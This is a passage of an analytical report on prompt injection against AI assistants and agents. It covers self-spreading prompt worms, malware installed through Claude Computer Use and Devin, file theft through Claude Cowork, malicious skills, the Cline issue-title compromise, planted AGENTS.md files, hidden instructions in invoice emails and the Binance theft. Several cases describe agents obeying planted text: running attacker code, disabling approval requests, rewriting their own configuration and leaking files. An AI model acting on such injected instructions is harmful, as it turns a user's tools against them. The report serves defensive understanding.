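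A language model produced the texts by repeatedly rewriting the ones that had spread best. Some promoted an ideology. Others contained instructions to take an action, such as advertising a cryptocurrency, deleting the user's files or running an installation script from an unknown source. The researchers tried four actions and, for each one, found texts that spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A text meant to steal secrets had some success on Gemini but failed completely on Haiku.

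The spread depended heavily on where an agent saved the text. Agents with the text in their soul file infected the next agent 55 per cent of the time. For agents that had saved it in another file, the figure was 17 per cent, mostly because they never tried to pass it on. The software loads the soul file at every start, so the agent doesn't have to come across the text again. A saved memory has the same advantage over an email that waits for retrieval.

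Some models refused outright. Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted the text from its own soul file and warned the other agent. Yet in tests by Zhang and colleagues, the same model saved false memories from most of the trained emails. One likely reason is that a false memory looks like an ordinary fact about the user, while a request to copy text to other agents is suspicious whatever else the text contains. Papadopoulos and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to self-replication even when the rest of the text was harmless. If this explanation is right, a worm's instructions to copy itself give models a reason for suspicion that is absent from simple data theft.

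The most encouraging result came when the researchers added one paragraph to an agent's soul file, warning it about "mind viruses" that try to spread themselves. Infections fell to almost none, and the warned agent often persuaded the infected one to remove the text. The researchers then tried to develop texts that would overcome the warning. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports that they tested more than 150 versions on Claude Haiku 4.5 over 15 rounds, and none got further than one agent.

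This result is much better than the one Riley Goodside got in 2022 by adding a warning to GPT-3's instructions. The models are newer, but the attack was also easier to warn against, because every worm must contain the instruction that the warning described. The warning may do little against an email with instructions for an assistant to forward one invoice.

The chain also favoured the attacker because most of its agents had nothing else to do. Agents that had other work often failed to pass the text on. When the researchers built a small imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, their method no longer produced texts that spread by persuasion alone. Agents there were more likely to treat the texts as suspicious, and other posts diluted the message. The researchers got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding a conventional program that overwrote the soul file.

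### When an outbreak grows

According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, if an infected agent infects each agent it meets with probability *p*, the text tends to spread when that agent meets more than 1/*p* others. When *p* is 55 per cent, that means at least two others. For email, *p* has to include several steps that the chain test left out.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that each infected assistant gets its text into 20 other people's mailboxes. Of these people, 30 per cent have a vulnerable assistant, which retrieves the text half the time and then copies it into outgoing mail 10 per cent of the time:

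20 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3 new infections

Each infection leads to fewer than one other, so the outbreak dies out. If the criminal starts with 100 infected assistants, they infect 30 more, those infect 9, and the total ends at about 143. Now suppose that assistants copy the text half the time:

20 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5 new infections

Each round is then 1.5 times as large as the one before, so a single infection leads to about 58 new ones in the tenth round. Growth slows when the text keeps returning to mailboxes that already have it. In this example, the number of new infections grows from round to round only if the copying rate is above one third.

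As a rough comparison, about one reply in five carried the worm in Morris II, a rate that covers both retrieval and copying. If Anna's assistant writes to 20 people and 30 per cent of them have a vulnerable assistant, it infects 20 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.2 others, just enough for the number of infections to grow. If half of all users notice the strange text and delete it before sending, the figure falls to 0.6.

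Defenders can influence every factor in this calculation, and it's enough to push the product below one:

- A company can limit how many people an assistant may write to without approval.
- The vendor can make the share of vulnerable assistants close to zero by changing its own servers, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak.
- The assistant can leave mail from unknown senders out of retrieval. Cohen and colleagues consider this, at the cost of less helpful answers. It would stop the attacker's first email better than the later copies, which come from people the recipient knows.
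- A model that refuses to copy the text, or software that catches the copy, lowers the last factor.

For the last of these, Cohen and colleagues built a detector that compares each draft with the emails the model has just read and warns the user if they overlap too much. In their main test, it caught every copy of the worm and wrongly flagged about one normal draft in 66. It was less accurate on a different collection of emails, and the researchers didn't test it against an attacker who knew how it worked. Such an attacker could have the model reword the text each time. However, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that rewording tends to degrade a message as it spreads, and that the texts that lasted usually included instructions to copy them exactly.

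The attacker controls the wording of the emails and how many to send at the start. Sending more emails produces more victims, but it doesn't make a shrinking outbreak grow.

### No mail worm outside the laboratory

As of August 2026, there was no sign of such a worm in real mail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes Morris II as proof that the attack is feasible, not as a worm observed on public email systems. The experiments in a later paper, *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), also took place in controlled research environments. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched real posts from Moltbook and found several attempts to start something similar, but no evidence of very successful spread.

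The lack of sightings is more reassuring for a worm like Morris II than for EchoLeak, because the worm fills replies with odd text and other people's private details. Somebody would probably have complained about a growing outbreak.

Spread between mailboxes has therefore not yet added to the observed harm from phishing, and a worm below the tipping point would add little. In the first example above, such a worm turns 100 infections into 143, which a criminal could also achieve by sending 43 per cent more emails. Papadopoulos and colleagues similarly argue that flooding Moltbook with posts would be easier than building a worm. A worm is more useful when the target is hard to reach from outside, such as an employee whose assistant reads only internal mail.

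Instructions that stay in memory fit the description of an amplifier better. Rehberger and Radware both planted them in ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users, and Zhang and colleagues planted them in several agents, using one email for each. Such instructions don't increase the number of victims, but they can prolong the harm to each one until the user thinks to check the assistant's memory.

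## Assistants made to download and run malware

A false memory can influence an assistant for months, but the attacker is still limited to what the assistant's tools can do. If one of those tools can run programs, the attacker only needs to use it once to install ordinary malware, which then runs without the assistant.

A person usually has to start malware that arrives by email, and Windows and macOS may prompt for permission before running a program from the internet. An assistant that operates the computer can start the program and grant permission itself, possibly while the user is away.

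### A "support tool" for Claude

In October 2024, Anthropic released a test version of Claude Computer Use, which operated a computer by looking at screenshots and running commands. Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs* describes how, a few days later, Johann Rehberger got it to install malware. The malware came from Sliver, a tool that professional security testers use to control computers remotely. Criminals often misuse Sliver, according to TechRadar's *Claude AI and other systems could be vulnerable*.

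Rehberger had Claude visit a web page that contained a planted instruction. The first attempts tried to get Claude to download a malicious program with typed commands, but Claude objected that the address was untrusted. Rehberger then used the kind of plain request a fraudster would make to a person, describing the program as a support tool. Claude clicked the link and downloaded the program. When it couldn't find the file, it searched the disk for it, then gave it permission to run and started it. The computer connected to Rehberger's server, which could then control it.

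The web page contained no instructions for searching the disk or changing permissions. Fraudsters who pose as technical support have to talk their victims through such steps, but Claude completed them without help. Its earlier refusal seems to have depended on how the request looked, since both versions would have installed the same program.

This was one success against a test product, on a machine Rehberger had set up for the purpose. At launch, Anthropic had warned about prompt injection and advised users to isolate Claude from sensitive data.

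Other agents that can operate a browser or run commands had similar problems. Ethiack's *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs* includes Rehberger's account of his attack on ChatGPT Operator, an OpenAI agent that browsed the web for its user. A planted post made Operator open the user's profile on another site, copy a private email address and paste it into a page that collected the data. OpenAI fixed the problem within weeks. In 2025 Rehberger also used a website to make Devin, an AI programmer, run Sliver.

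In July 2026, Mozilla's 0DIN programme got Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, to open a remote connection to an attacker. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Agentic coding tools have access to everything they need for this* that the project Claude was working on contained no malicious code. The researchers had put the malicious code in a DNS record, an entry in the system that matches internet names to addresses, so a scan of the project's files would not have found it. Claude ran the code while trying to fix an error.

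There is less evidence about later versions of Claude Computer Use. Brodt and colleagues list another successful attack on it, citing a talk that Rehberger gave in December 2025. But the slides, Embrace The Red's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), include the demonstration from 2024, so this may be the same result counted twice. None of these reports gives a success rate, so they don't show whether newer models follow injected instructions less often.

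### Files stolen through Claude Cowork

In January 2026, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an assistant for everyday work. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*, explains that it runs on the employee's computer, where it can read files, run commands and browse websites while signed in to the employee's accounts. Programmers had used such agents for some time, but Cowork was also meant for people who had never typed a command.

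Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described how a document could make Cowork steal its user's files. In the demonstration, the user gave Cowork access to a folder of confidential property files and uploaded a Word document presented as a "skill", a set of instructions for a particular kind of task. People share skills online, as they do spreadsheet templates. This one contained further instructions in tiny white text.

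When the user asked Cowork to use the skill to analyse the files, Cowork uploaded the largest file to the attacker's account. The file was a loan estimate with financial details and parts of Social Security numbers. Cowork never asked for approval.

Anthropic had tried to prevent such leaks by running Claude's commands inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that could contact very few internet addresses. One permitted address belonged to Anthropic's service for developers. The hidden text supplied the attacker's key to that service, so the upload went through the permitted address into the attacker's account. EchoLeak had used a Microsoft address in a similar way.

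The demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. PromptArmor considers Opus 4.5 more resistant, but Opus 4.5 leaked customer records by the same route in a second test. In that test, the user uploaded a malicious guide while developing an AI tool.

Rehberger had reported the underlying flaw in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed. Anthropic acknowledged it but had not fixed it. The company told Cowork's users to avoid giving it access to sensitive files and to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". PromptArmor agrees with Willison that this is unfair to people who don't program. The advice about files was also hard to follow, since Anthropic encouraged people to use Cowork to organise their desktops. Anthropic began updating the virtual machine after the report, according to *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data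 Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026).

The attacker could get the file with the tools Cowork already had, so this attack installed no malware, and antivirus software would have had no malicious program to find.

### Add-ons that are plain malware

Criminals also publish malicious skills for people to install. ESET (2026), a security company, examined 900,000 skills from public collections between March and May 2026. It classed more than 3,000 as malicious, about one in 300, and another 25,000 as suspicious. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the number of malicious skills grew from about 600 during the study. Part of the increase may reflect the total number of skills, which ESET says is rising rapidly.

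Not all of these are prompt injections. A skill can include programs as well as written instructions. If it contains a program that steals passwords, it is ordinary malware, and the promise of a more capable assistant is only the bait. The program would be just as dangerous if the user ran it without AI. If the skill contains text that makes the assistant disregard its user, it is a prompt injection, like the document in the Cowork demonstration.

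Some of the skills ESET found downloaded malware or used hacking tools such as Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows, while others overrode the user's instructions or subtly changed how the agent behaved. ESET also found "security" skills that did no harm but offered no real protection. The published totals don't separate injected text from malicious programs, so "3,000 malicious skills" is not a count of prompt injections.

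Later reports mostly concern the plain kind. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes findings by the security company Acronis about the open-source assistant OpenClaw. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports on attackers who copied existing skills and later added code to steal login details. Zenity Labs, which found these skills, counted 1.7 million downloads for one family of them. The number of victims could be much lower, since one person may download a skill several times and some downloads may have happened before the attackers added the harmful code.

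Criminals have long done the same with browser extensions and phone apps. A malicious skill may do more damage than a malicious extension because an assistant often has access to files, mail and accounts at once. But the user still has to choose to install it, so the usual advice about software from strangers applies. ESET's Jake Moore suggests being wary of any tool that requests broad access for a simple task.

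### How an issue title led to 4,000 downloads

The best-documented real incident began with Cline, a coding tool whose developers set up Claude in December 2025 to respond to "issues", the problem reports that users file on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file one. The issue's title went straight into Claude's input, and Claude had permission to run commands.

In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan (2026) describes testing this on a copy of the project. Khan made the title look like an error message and wrote in it that Claude needed to install a helper program. Claude Opus 4.5 installed it in every attempt. Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January and followed up three times, but received only a ticket number. Khan made the flaw public on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable system the same day.

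Someone other than Khan had already used this attack. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from 28 January with a malicious title copied from Khan's then-public test project. The attacker's code ran on the machine where Claude handled issues and planted altered files, which Cline's nightly release process later reused. This gave the attacker the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

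Cline believed it had cancelled all of those credentials, but it had deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, the attacker used the one that still worked to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. It remained available for eight hours, and *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads.

The altered version also installed OpenClaw without users' consent. OpenClaw is not malware, and Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter proving a point, but a criminal with the same credentials could have installed a password stealer.

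Bargury's evidence that the attack began with prompt injection is strong but circumstantial. Before the deleted issue was found, Khan could only call Claude's handling of issues the "most obvious path" into the project. The injection also explains only the first part of the attack. It got Claude to run the attacker's code on one machine, and the program then reached developers through the normal installation process, whether or not they used an assistant to install it.

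### Instructions in the Downloads folder

An incident from October 2026 looks more like an ordinary criminal attack. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes how the company's software stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a package of ready-made code. Other researchers had already identified this package as part of a malware campaign that had gone largely unnoticed for about two years.

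The agent was following instructions in a text file called AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder. Codex and similar agents look for a file with this name when they start work in a folder, and they treat its contents as the owner's instructions. The owner or a colleague normally writes it, but this one was disguised as engineering notes, and nobody knew how it had got there.

Forever thinks a website could have put the file there. A browser may save a file to Downloads without asking, and the protections that stop downloaded programs from running don't apply to text. The company built a web page that did this and reproduced the attack on Codex, using the attacker's file and package on an isolated machine. It also got a version to work on Claude Code. The tests show that this route is possible, but they don't prove the attacker used it. For example, malware already on the computer could have written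 the file, in which case the agent would not have been the way in.

The file made the agent rewrite its own configuration before installing anything. Amazon's coding tool Kiro had a similar weakness, which Amazon fixed in June 2026. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) explains that hidden instructions on a web page could make Kiro change a settings file and so run the attacker's commands. In AgentForger, too, the attacker's instructions turned off approval requests.

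Forever, which sells protection against the attack, reports that about half of its customers have someone running a coding agent in the Downloads folder. A customer is counted if even one person does this, so the share of employees may be lower. Still, ordinary users have reason to run an assistant like Cowork there, since Downloads is one of the folders that most needs tidying.

An experiment from August 2026 suggests how readily agents install software they read about. Alon Hertz searched 6,214 websites of large companies and defence contractors for documentation files written for AI agents. *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (Heaton, 2026) reports that 120 of the files named packages or web domains that nobody had registered. Hertz registered some of the names and published harmless packages under them that reported back when installed.

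The first report of an installation came from a Fortune 500 company in under an hour, and a few dozen more followed, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. The reports show that agents including Claude and Codex started the installations, but not whether a person had approved them. This was not prompt injection, because the instructions were in genuine documentation and the agents were meant to follow them. But a criminal who registered the same names could have reached those companies without writing any instructions to an AI.

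In the Cline case, injected text led an assistant to run an attacker's code on a real machine. In Forever's case, the agent came close to installing known malware. Neither is a confirmed case of an assistant infecting an ordinary user's computer. Malicious skills have caused more of the observed damage, and they mostly rely on a person to install them.

### The seven stages of "promptware"

Brodt and colleagues propose the name "promptware" for prompts that use a model to behave like malware. They describe its attacks with a "kill chain", a list of stages that security teams use to plan where to stop an intruder. The last column below shows how many attacks reached each stage in the 36 incidents and studies they reviewed, which date from February 2023 to January 2026.

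| Stage | What happens | Attacks out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's input | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text overcomes the model's restrictions, for instance by jailbreaking | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The model finds out what data and tools it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The instruction survives beyond one use | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker sends the assistant new instructions | 2 |
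| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, programs or people | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets a result, such as stolen data | 36 |

In a conventional attack, intruders study the target before breaking in. Here reconnaissance comes later, because a model has to read the malicious email or web page before the attack can gather information about the target. In most of the attacks, though, the researchers had designed the prompt for a particular product and already knew which tools it had.

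The paper gives inconsistent totals for attacks that reached four or more stages. The abstract gives at least 21, and the introduction at least 15. The table of incidents lists 22, of which 13 reached four stages and nine reached five, the maximum. The figure of 15 matches the table's count for 2025 and January 2026 alone. The figure of 21 may come from a passage that counts two five-stage attacks in 2024, where the table has three.

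None of the three attacks from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then. Brodt and colleagues interpret this as prompt injection becoming more like malware. Products also gained memory and more tools during those years, which gave attackers more stages to reach. Because the researchers chose prominent cases, these proportions don't describe attacks in general.

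Some of the classifications are generous. Nine of the 17 attacks counted as having persistence only left text in a mailbox, document or similar store until the assistant retrieved it, as EchoLeak did. An ordinary phishing email also stays in the mailbox. The table also counts EchoLeak as privilege escalation because Copilot automatically mixed outside mail with private data, although the attack did not have to overcome a refusal. Without privilege escalation, EchoLeak would have three stages.

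The number of stages is also a poor guide to the damage an attack does. ZombAIs has only three stages, yet it gave Rehberger control of the whole computer. Morris II has five, but its main version sent private details to people other than the attacker.

### Is a prompt a kind of malware?

The comparison is most useful for planning defences. If developers can't reliably keep malicious text away from a model, they can still try to stop the later stages of an attack. Brodt and colleagues point out that an assistant is less dangerous if an injection can't persist, spread or do anything important. They found several kinds of defence against the first two stages, but only three each against lateral movement and command and control, and none against reconnaissance. The measures that reliably prevent an attack also tend to make the assistant less useful.

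In the Cline case, Khan's advice included removing Claude's permission to run commands and keeping stored files out of the release process. Either change would have stopped the attack even if Claude had followed the malicious title. Cancelling the right credential would have blocked the altered release at a later stage. A company focused only on detecting malicious titles would have missed all three measures.

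A prompt is less dependable than a program. Malware written for a particular version of Windows will usually do the same thing on each computer that runs it, whereas an update to the model can stop a prompt from working anywhere. Brodt and colleagues accept that execution is uncertain, but they define promptware by what the prompt is designed to do.

A second objection to calling a prompt malware is that it has no code of its own, though a malicious script is also just text until another program interprets it. Phishing may be a better comparison, since it also uses text to persuade a reader to do something harmful, and a phishing email is not usually called malware unless it carries some. Rehberger likewise describes the attack on Operator as social engineering, and Claude ran the "support tool" only after a request that might have fooled a person.

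On this view, ZombAIs was phishing until Claude started the program and ordinary malware from then on. Brodt and colleagues partly agree, writing that in ZombAIs and the attack on Devin, the model only gave the attacker initial access, and the remote control ran entirely outside it. Only two of their 36 cases involved remote control through prompts: an attack on ChatGPT's memory in 2024, and Reprompt. "Malware" fits those two better, because the attacker could keep giving the assistant new instructions without installing a program.

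The review also contains little evidence of crime, since most of its entries are demonstrations by researchers. The main financial loss it describes occurred in November 2024, when Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, lost $47,000. Freysa was a public game in which people paid to try to persuade the agent to hand over the money, so the loss is a poor guide to the risk for someone using a mail assistant.

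The choice of word matters less for an attack that ends by installing a program, because defences against ordinary malware still apply to the installation. Forever's software blocked a package already known to be malicious, as it could have done if a person had tried to install it, and did not need to recognise the instructions in the Downloads folder. A new package might have got through, as new malware also can when a person runs it.

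## Campaigns found in real mail, 2025 and 2026

Criminals have begun to put text aimed at AI models into fraudulent email. Security companies have found it in fake invoices, password phishing and messages with malicious attachments. There is much less evidence that anyone's assistant acted on it, and most of the hidden text was meant for spam filters, not assistants.

### An invoice with a hidden line

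On 22 October 2026 Sublime Security, a company that sells email protection, saw a campaign of fake invoices sent mainly to financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts. Sublime's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists the company's 26 October post about the campaign as *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents*.

In *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, Trent (2026) describes emails whose senders posed as a founder or chief executive of the controller's own company. The invoices were for about $88,000 and appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company. The senders also added a made-up chain of earlier replies and a 10 per cent discount that was about to expire.

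This is a standard way to commit business email compromise. In early August, Microsoft had found more than a million emails that followed the same plan, according to *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026). Those senders posed as top executives and told accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. They included an invented exchange with the software company ServiceNow to make the request look genuine.

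The October emails also contained a line that the controller couldn't see. The attackers wrote it to make any AI agent handling the mail forward the message, with its PDF invoice unchanged, to an address at the controller's company. The address looked like one for accounts payable, the staff who pay suppliers. The attackers hid the line with both tiny white text and invisible Unicode tag characters.

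The attackers had apparently researched their targets, because the address included a variation of the controller's username. Many mail systems ignore this kind of addition and deliver to the mailbox named in the rest of the address. The forwarded invoice would therefore have arrived only if the company had a mailbox with the name the attackers chose. Trent doesn't say whether any of the targets had one.

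### Why forwarding would be enough

This is a modest request compared with the thefts that researchers have demonstrated, because the agent doesn't have to find private data, pay anyone or change a bank account. An agent that can't make payments may still be able to forward mail, and forwarding an invoice to the people who pay invoices is normal office work. Little about the request would trigger a model's training to refuse suspicious requests, except that it came from the email itself.

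The message also stays inside the company, so defences that look for data going to outside addresses would not stop it. Willison's lethal trifecta, a test for data theft, doesn't cover it either.

Forwarding can also make the fraud more convincing. An accounts clerk who receives the invoice directly sees an email from a stranger using the chief executive's name. If the controller's agent forwards it, the clerk sees a message from the controller's real account, with the chief executive's apparent approval below, and may assume the controller has checked it. Trent adds that some companies feed such mailboxes into an automated process, where the invoice could join the queue before anyone reads it.

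An agent that forwards a fake invoice removes the need to fool the controller, but a person or payment system still has to pay it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one controller in 20 would forward the invoice, and that accounts staff pay one in five of the fake invoices they get from the controller. The fraud then succeeds at 1 per cent of companies. At companies where an agent forwards the invoice half the time, it succeeds at about 10 per cent. If accounts staff refuse to pay any invoice without a matching order, the fraud fails at all of them, no matter how often the agent forwards the invoice.

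Sublime tested the emails on several models. According to Trent, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting the message. In the last case the hidden text backfired, because the assistant warned the user about an invoice they might otherwise have believed.

Trent reports what the models wrote, but doesn't report that any of them forwarded the email. Trent also gives no success rate, so the campaign doesn't give a value for the obey rate *q* in the earlier calculations. A model that never mentioned the hidden text may have ignored it, or the software may have removed the characters before the model received them. Trent doesn't mention any company losing money.

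### What the hidden line costs the attacker

Criminals can add a hidden instruction to a million emails with almost no effort, so it may be worth doing even if assistants rarely obey, but it also makes the emails easier to detect. Sublime's detection picked up the hidden instruction and the tag characters, along with signs of the visible fraud that would have been there anyway, such as a request for money from a first-time sender.

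In the invented phishing campaign from earlier, 60 per cent of 1,000 emails got past the filters and ordinary phishing caught 15 people. If the hidden line cut the share getting through to 50 per cent, ordinary phishing would catch 12.5 people and the assistant route would add 37.5*q*, where *q* is the obey rate. The total would return to 15 when *q* is about 7 per cent. Below that rate, the criminal would catch more people by leaving the line out.

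Trent expects the technique to spread, as fraud with QR codes and calendar invitations did. Trent says criminals adopted those earlier methods once they had produced returns. No returns from the October campaign have been made public, and Trent describes injection aimed at mail agents as still experimental.

### An email for the person and the summary

Two weeks before Sublime saw its campaign, the security company Barracuda described a different one that only required an assistant able to summarise mail.

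The email looked like internal correspondence. Mascellino reports that its "From" and "To" lines showed the same mailbox, and that it came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that judge senders by reputation. Its attachment was locked with a password, which often prevents scanners from looking inside, and the message gave the recipient the password. Opening the file would have led to stolen login details or malware.

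If the recipient overlooked the email, the hidden text could still make their assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent in a summary, and so lead them to go back and open it. As with the false warnings, how much this helps the attacker depends on how much people trust the summary.

Barracuda's real-world examples also included an invoice email whose hidden text told the assistant to list changing a supplier's payment details as an urgent task in its summary. Gibney's laboratory test had left out this step, which would get the criminals the money. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign with the locked attachment was.

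The two October campaigns would work against different targets. The emails that Barracuda found could affect many people because almost any mail assistant can write a summary, but each person would still have to be fooled. The emails that Sublime found needed an agent that could send mail without approval. Fewer people have one, but that agent could act before the controller had read anything.

### Text written for the filter

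These campaigns were unusual for their time. In June 2026, Sublime Security reported in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that "almost all" of the prompt injection it was seeing was meant to get a harmless verdict from AI security tools. Many mail scanners now use a language model or another trained model to judge incoming messages, and attackers add hidden text to influence the judgement. This filter evasion does not involve the recipient's assistant, if they have one.

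Sublime calls an attack on a user's mail agent "direct" prompt injection and filter evasion "indirect", but most researchers would call both indirect. Someone who reads that most injection in Sublime's data is "indirect" could easily conclude that criminals are mostly attacking assistants, when Sublime means that they are mostly trying to evade filters.

In *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, Bertiger and Wescott explain the method with two emails that Sublime caught. One was a fake cloud storage renewal notice. The attacker had copied the small print of a real Adidas newsletter into it at a font size of zero. Filters normally let messages about sportswear discounts through, and the attacker hoped that enough of this text would outweigh the signs of fraud. The other email, about health insurance, contained a passage from a romance novel in nearly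 the same colour as the background. Bertiger and Wescott think the attacker wanted it to look like a story from a subscription newsletter.

The two passages probably don't count as prompt injection, because they contain no instructions and are only meant to change a classifier's verdict. Spammers padded their messages with irrelevant prose to fool statistical filters long before language models existed.

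Other cases do contain an instruction to the AI. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice, sent on 6 September 2025, that the security company StrongestLayer analysed. Its hidden section contained irrelevant comments in several languages, probably to confuse scanners that check which language a message is in. It also contained an instruction for any language model reading the email to classify it as benign, and an innocent explanation of the invoice for the model to use.

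In a similar campaign that Sublime described in June, attackers used hacked business accounts and fake reply threads to send people to pages that stole their passwords. After the lure, they added a second passage meant for AI systems. Sublime considered this closer to the published demonstrations than the newsletter and novel were.

TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* describes a phishing email aimed at Gmail users that contained hidden code closely resembling a prompt. The researcher who found it thought the code was meant for the AI tools that security teams use to sort alerts, but could not rule out that it was random filler or a false trail.

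Attackers have tried the same approach on tools that analyse malware. In June 2025 Check Point Research reported on a malicious program that contained instructions for AI analysers to declare it clean. The instructions did not work on the models Check Point tried. In IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI*, Wescott reports "a few dozen" distinct cases of the hidden newsletters and novels in a single week and adds, "We did not see it work".

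If filter evasion did work, it would also increase ordinary phishing, including against people who have never used an AI assistant. In the invented campaign, if 66 per cent of emails got past the filters instead of 60, the number of ordinary victims would rise from 15 to 16.5. The number of people attacked through their assistants would also rise by a tenth.

### Two million emails a day, and no instructions found

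Counts of hidden text can mislead even more than counts of "indirect" injections. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes what Microsoft found when it searched its customers' mail for instructions hidden from people.

The team searched for Unicode tag characters. The first version of the search kept matching harmless messages that contained the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, which are made with the same characters. After the team excluded those emojis, most of the remaining matches were also harmless. They came from mail security systems, mailbox providers, and researchers who were forwarding or testing messages of this kind.

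On 8 February 2026, the search for prompt injections flagged about 21,000 messages. The next day it flagged more than 1.3 million, and the daily count peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February. These counts alone are not enough to conclude that this was the largest recorded attack on AI assistants.

Microsoft's team then read a sample of the messages, which offered loans and credit to businesses, and found no instructions to an AI. The senders had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding". A person sees the normal word, but a filter that searches for that exact sequence of letters misses it. A trained classifier may also have trouble, because it splits text into familiar pieces and the extra character breaks one up.

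One operation sent nearly all of the flagged messages. About 96 per cent came from finance-themed domains whose names combined the same few dozen words. The operation sent its mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service, and sent very little at weekends. It used the characters heavily until 15 May, but its wider phishing campaign started before it adopted them and continued after it had largely dropped them.

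The invisible characters don't seem to have helped the senders much. Microsoft's filter flagged more than 99 per cent of the messages through checks that did not depend on detecting the characters, such as checks on the sender's reputation. ActiveCampaign says its moderation system reaches the same verdict on such messages with or without the characters. Ordinary mail so rarely contains them that they are also a reliable sign of a suspicious message.

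Microsoft read only a sample of the millions of messages, so it could have missed a few with real instructions. The search would also have missed instructions in white text, in a page's source code or in plain view. Still, the search is some of the best evidence that hidden instructions for assistants were rare in early 2026. Microsoft handles an enormous amount of mail, and its search for one of the best-known ways to hide instructions found mostly flags, security software and other researchers before the loan emails arrived. Eight months later, Sublime's October campaign used the same characters to hide a real instruction.

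### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, a week after Sublime saw the fake invoices, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in the largest theft involving an AI tool. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Reports that the hackers had used Binance's own AI against it made the theft sound like the worst case researchers had been warning about.

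*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives Binance's account of the attack. In June, an engineer who worked on the company's wallets, the systems that hold and send its customers' cryptocurrency, clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the wallet team.

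In September the hackers approached a second engineer through a job-hunting site. After two interviews for an invented job, the engineer downloaded an "assignment" onto a work computer. The file contained malware that Binance's security software did not detect, and the hackers gained control of the computer.

According to *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the attacker used the compromised computer "plus an internal AI tool" on 20 October to take over the computers of two wallet developers, one of them the engineer from June. Nine days later, the attacker logged on to one of those computers, used credentials stolen from the other and ran a malicious script. The first transfers left within minutes of each other, and the last followed nearly four hours later.

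None of these accounts describes this as prompt injection. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) quotes Binance's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling", which could mean several things. The hackers controlled an engineer's computer, so they may have used the tool as the engineer could. They may have altered the tool. They could also have planted text for it to read, but nothing Binance has published suggests this.

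If the attackers used the tool through the engineer's account, they were using stolen access and didn't need an injection. Binance's first public statement, *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, mentioned an engineer's compromised laptop but no AI tool. The company has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, and has hired a security firm whose review of the incident may establish what happened.

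Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, considers the tool the only new element. Segal says of the other steps, "None of it required a model" (The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). A fake advertisement, a fake recruiter and stolen credentials are ordinary phishing and malware.

The case does support one part of the argument about assistants, that their privileges matter regardless of who uses them. The compromise spread from one engineer's computer to two others with the help of a tool that evidently had access beyond the first machine. A successful injection into the same tool might have had a similar effect, as David C assumes when advising designers. But the $6.3 billion doesn't belong in a count of losses to prompt injection, because no published account attributes the theft to injection. The sum is more than twice what IC3 recorded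 for all business email compromise in 2025, so it would make up almost all of any total that included it.

### Instructions on web pages

Companies have also found injections in use outside email. In *Fooling AI Agents*, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports fraud through hidden text on websites.

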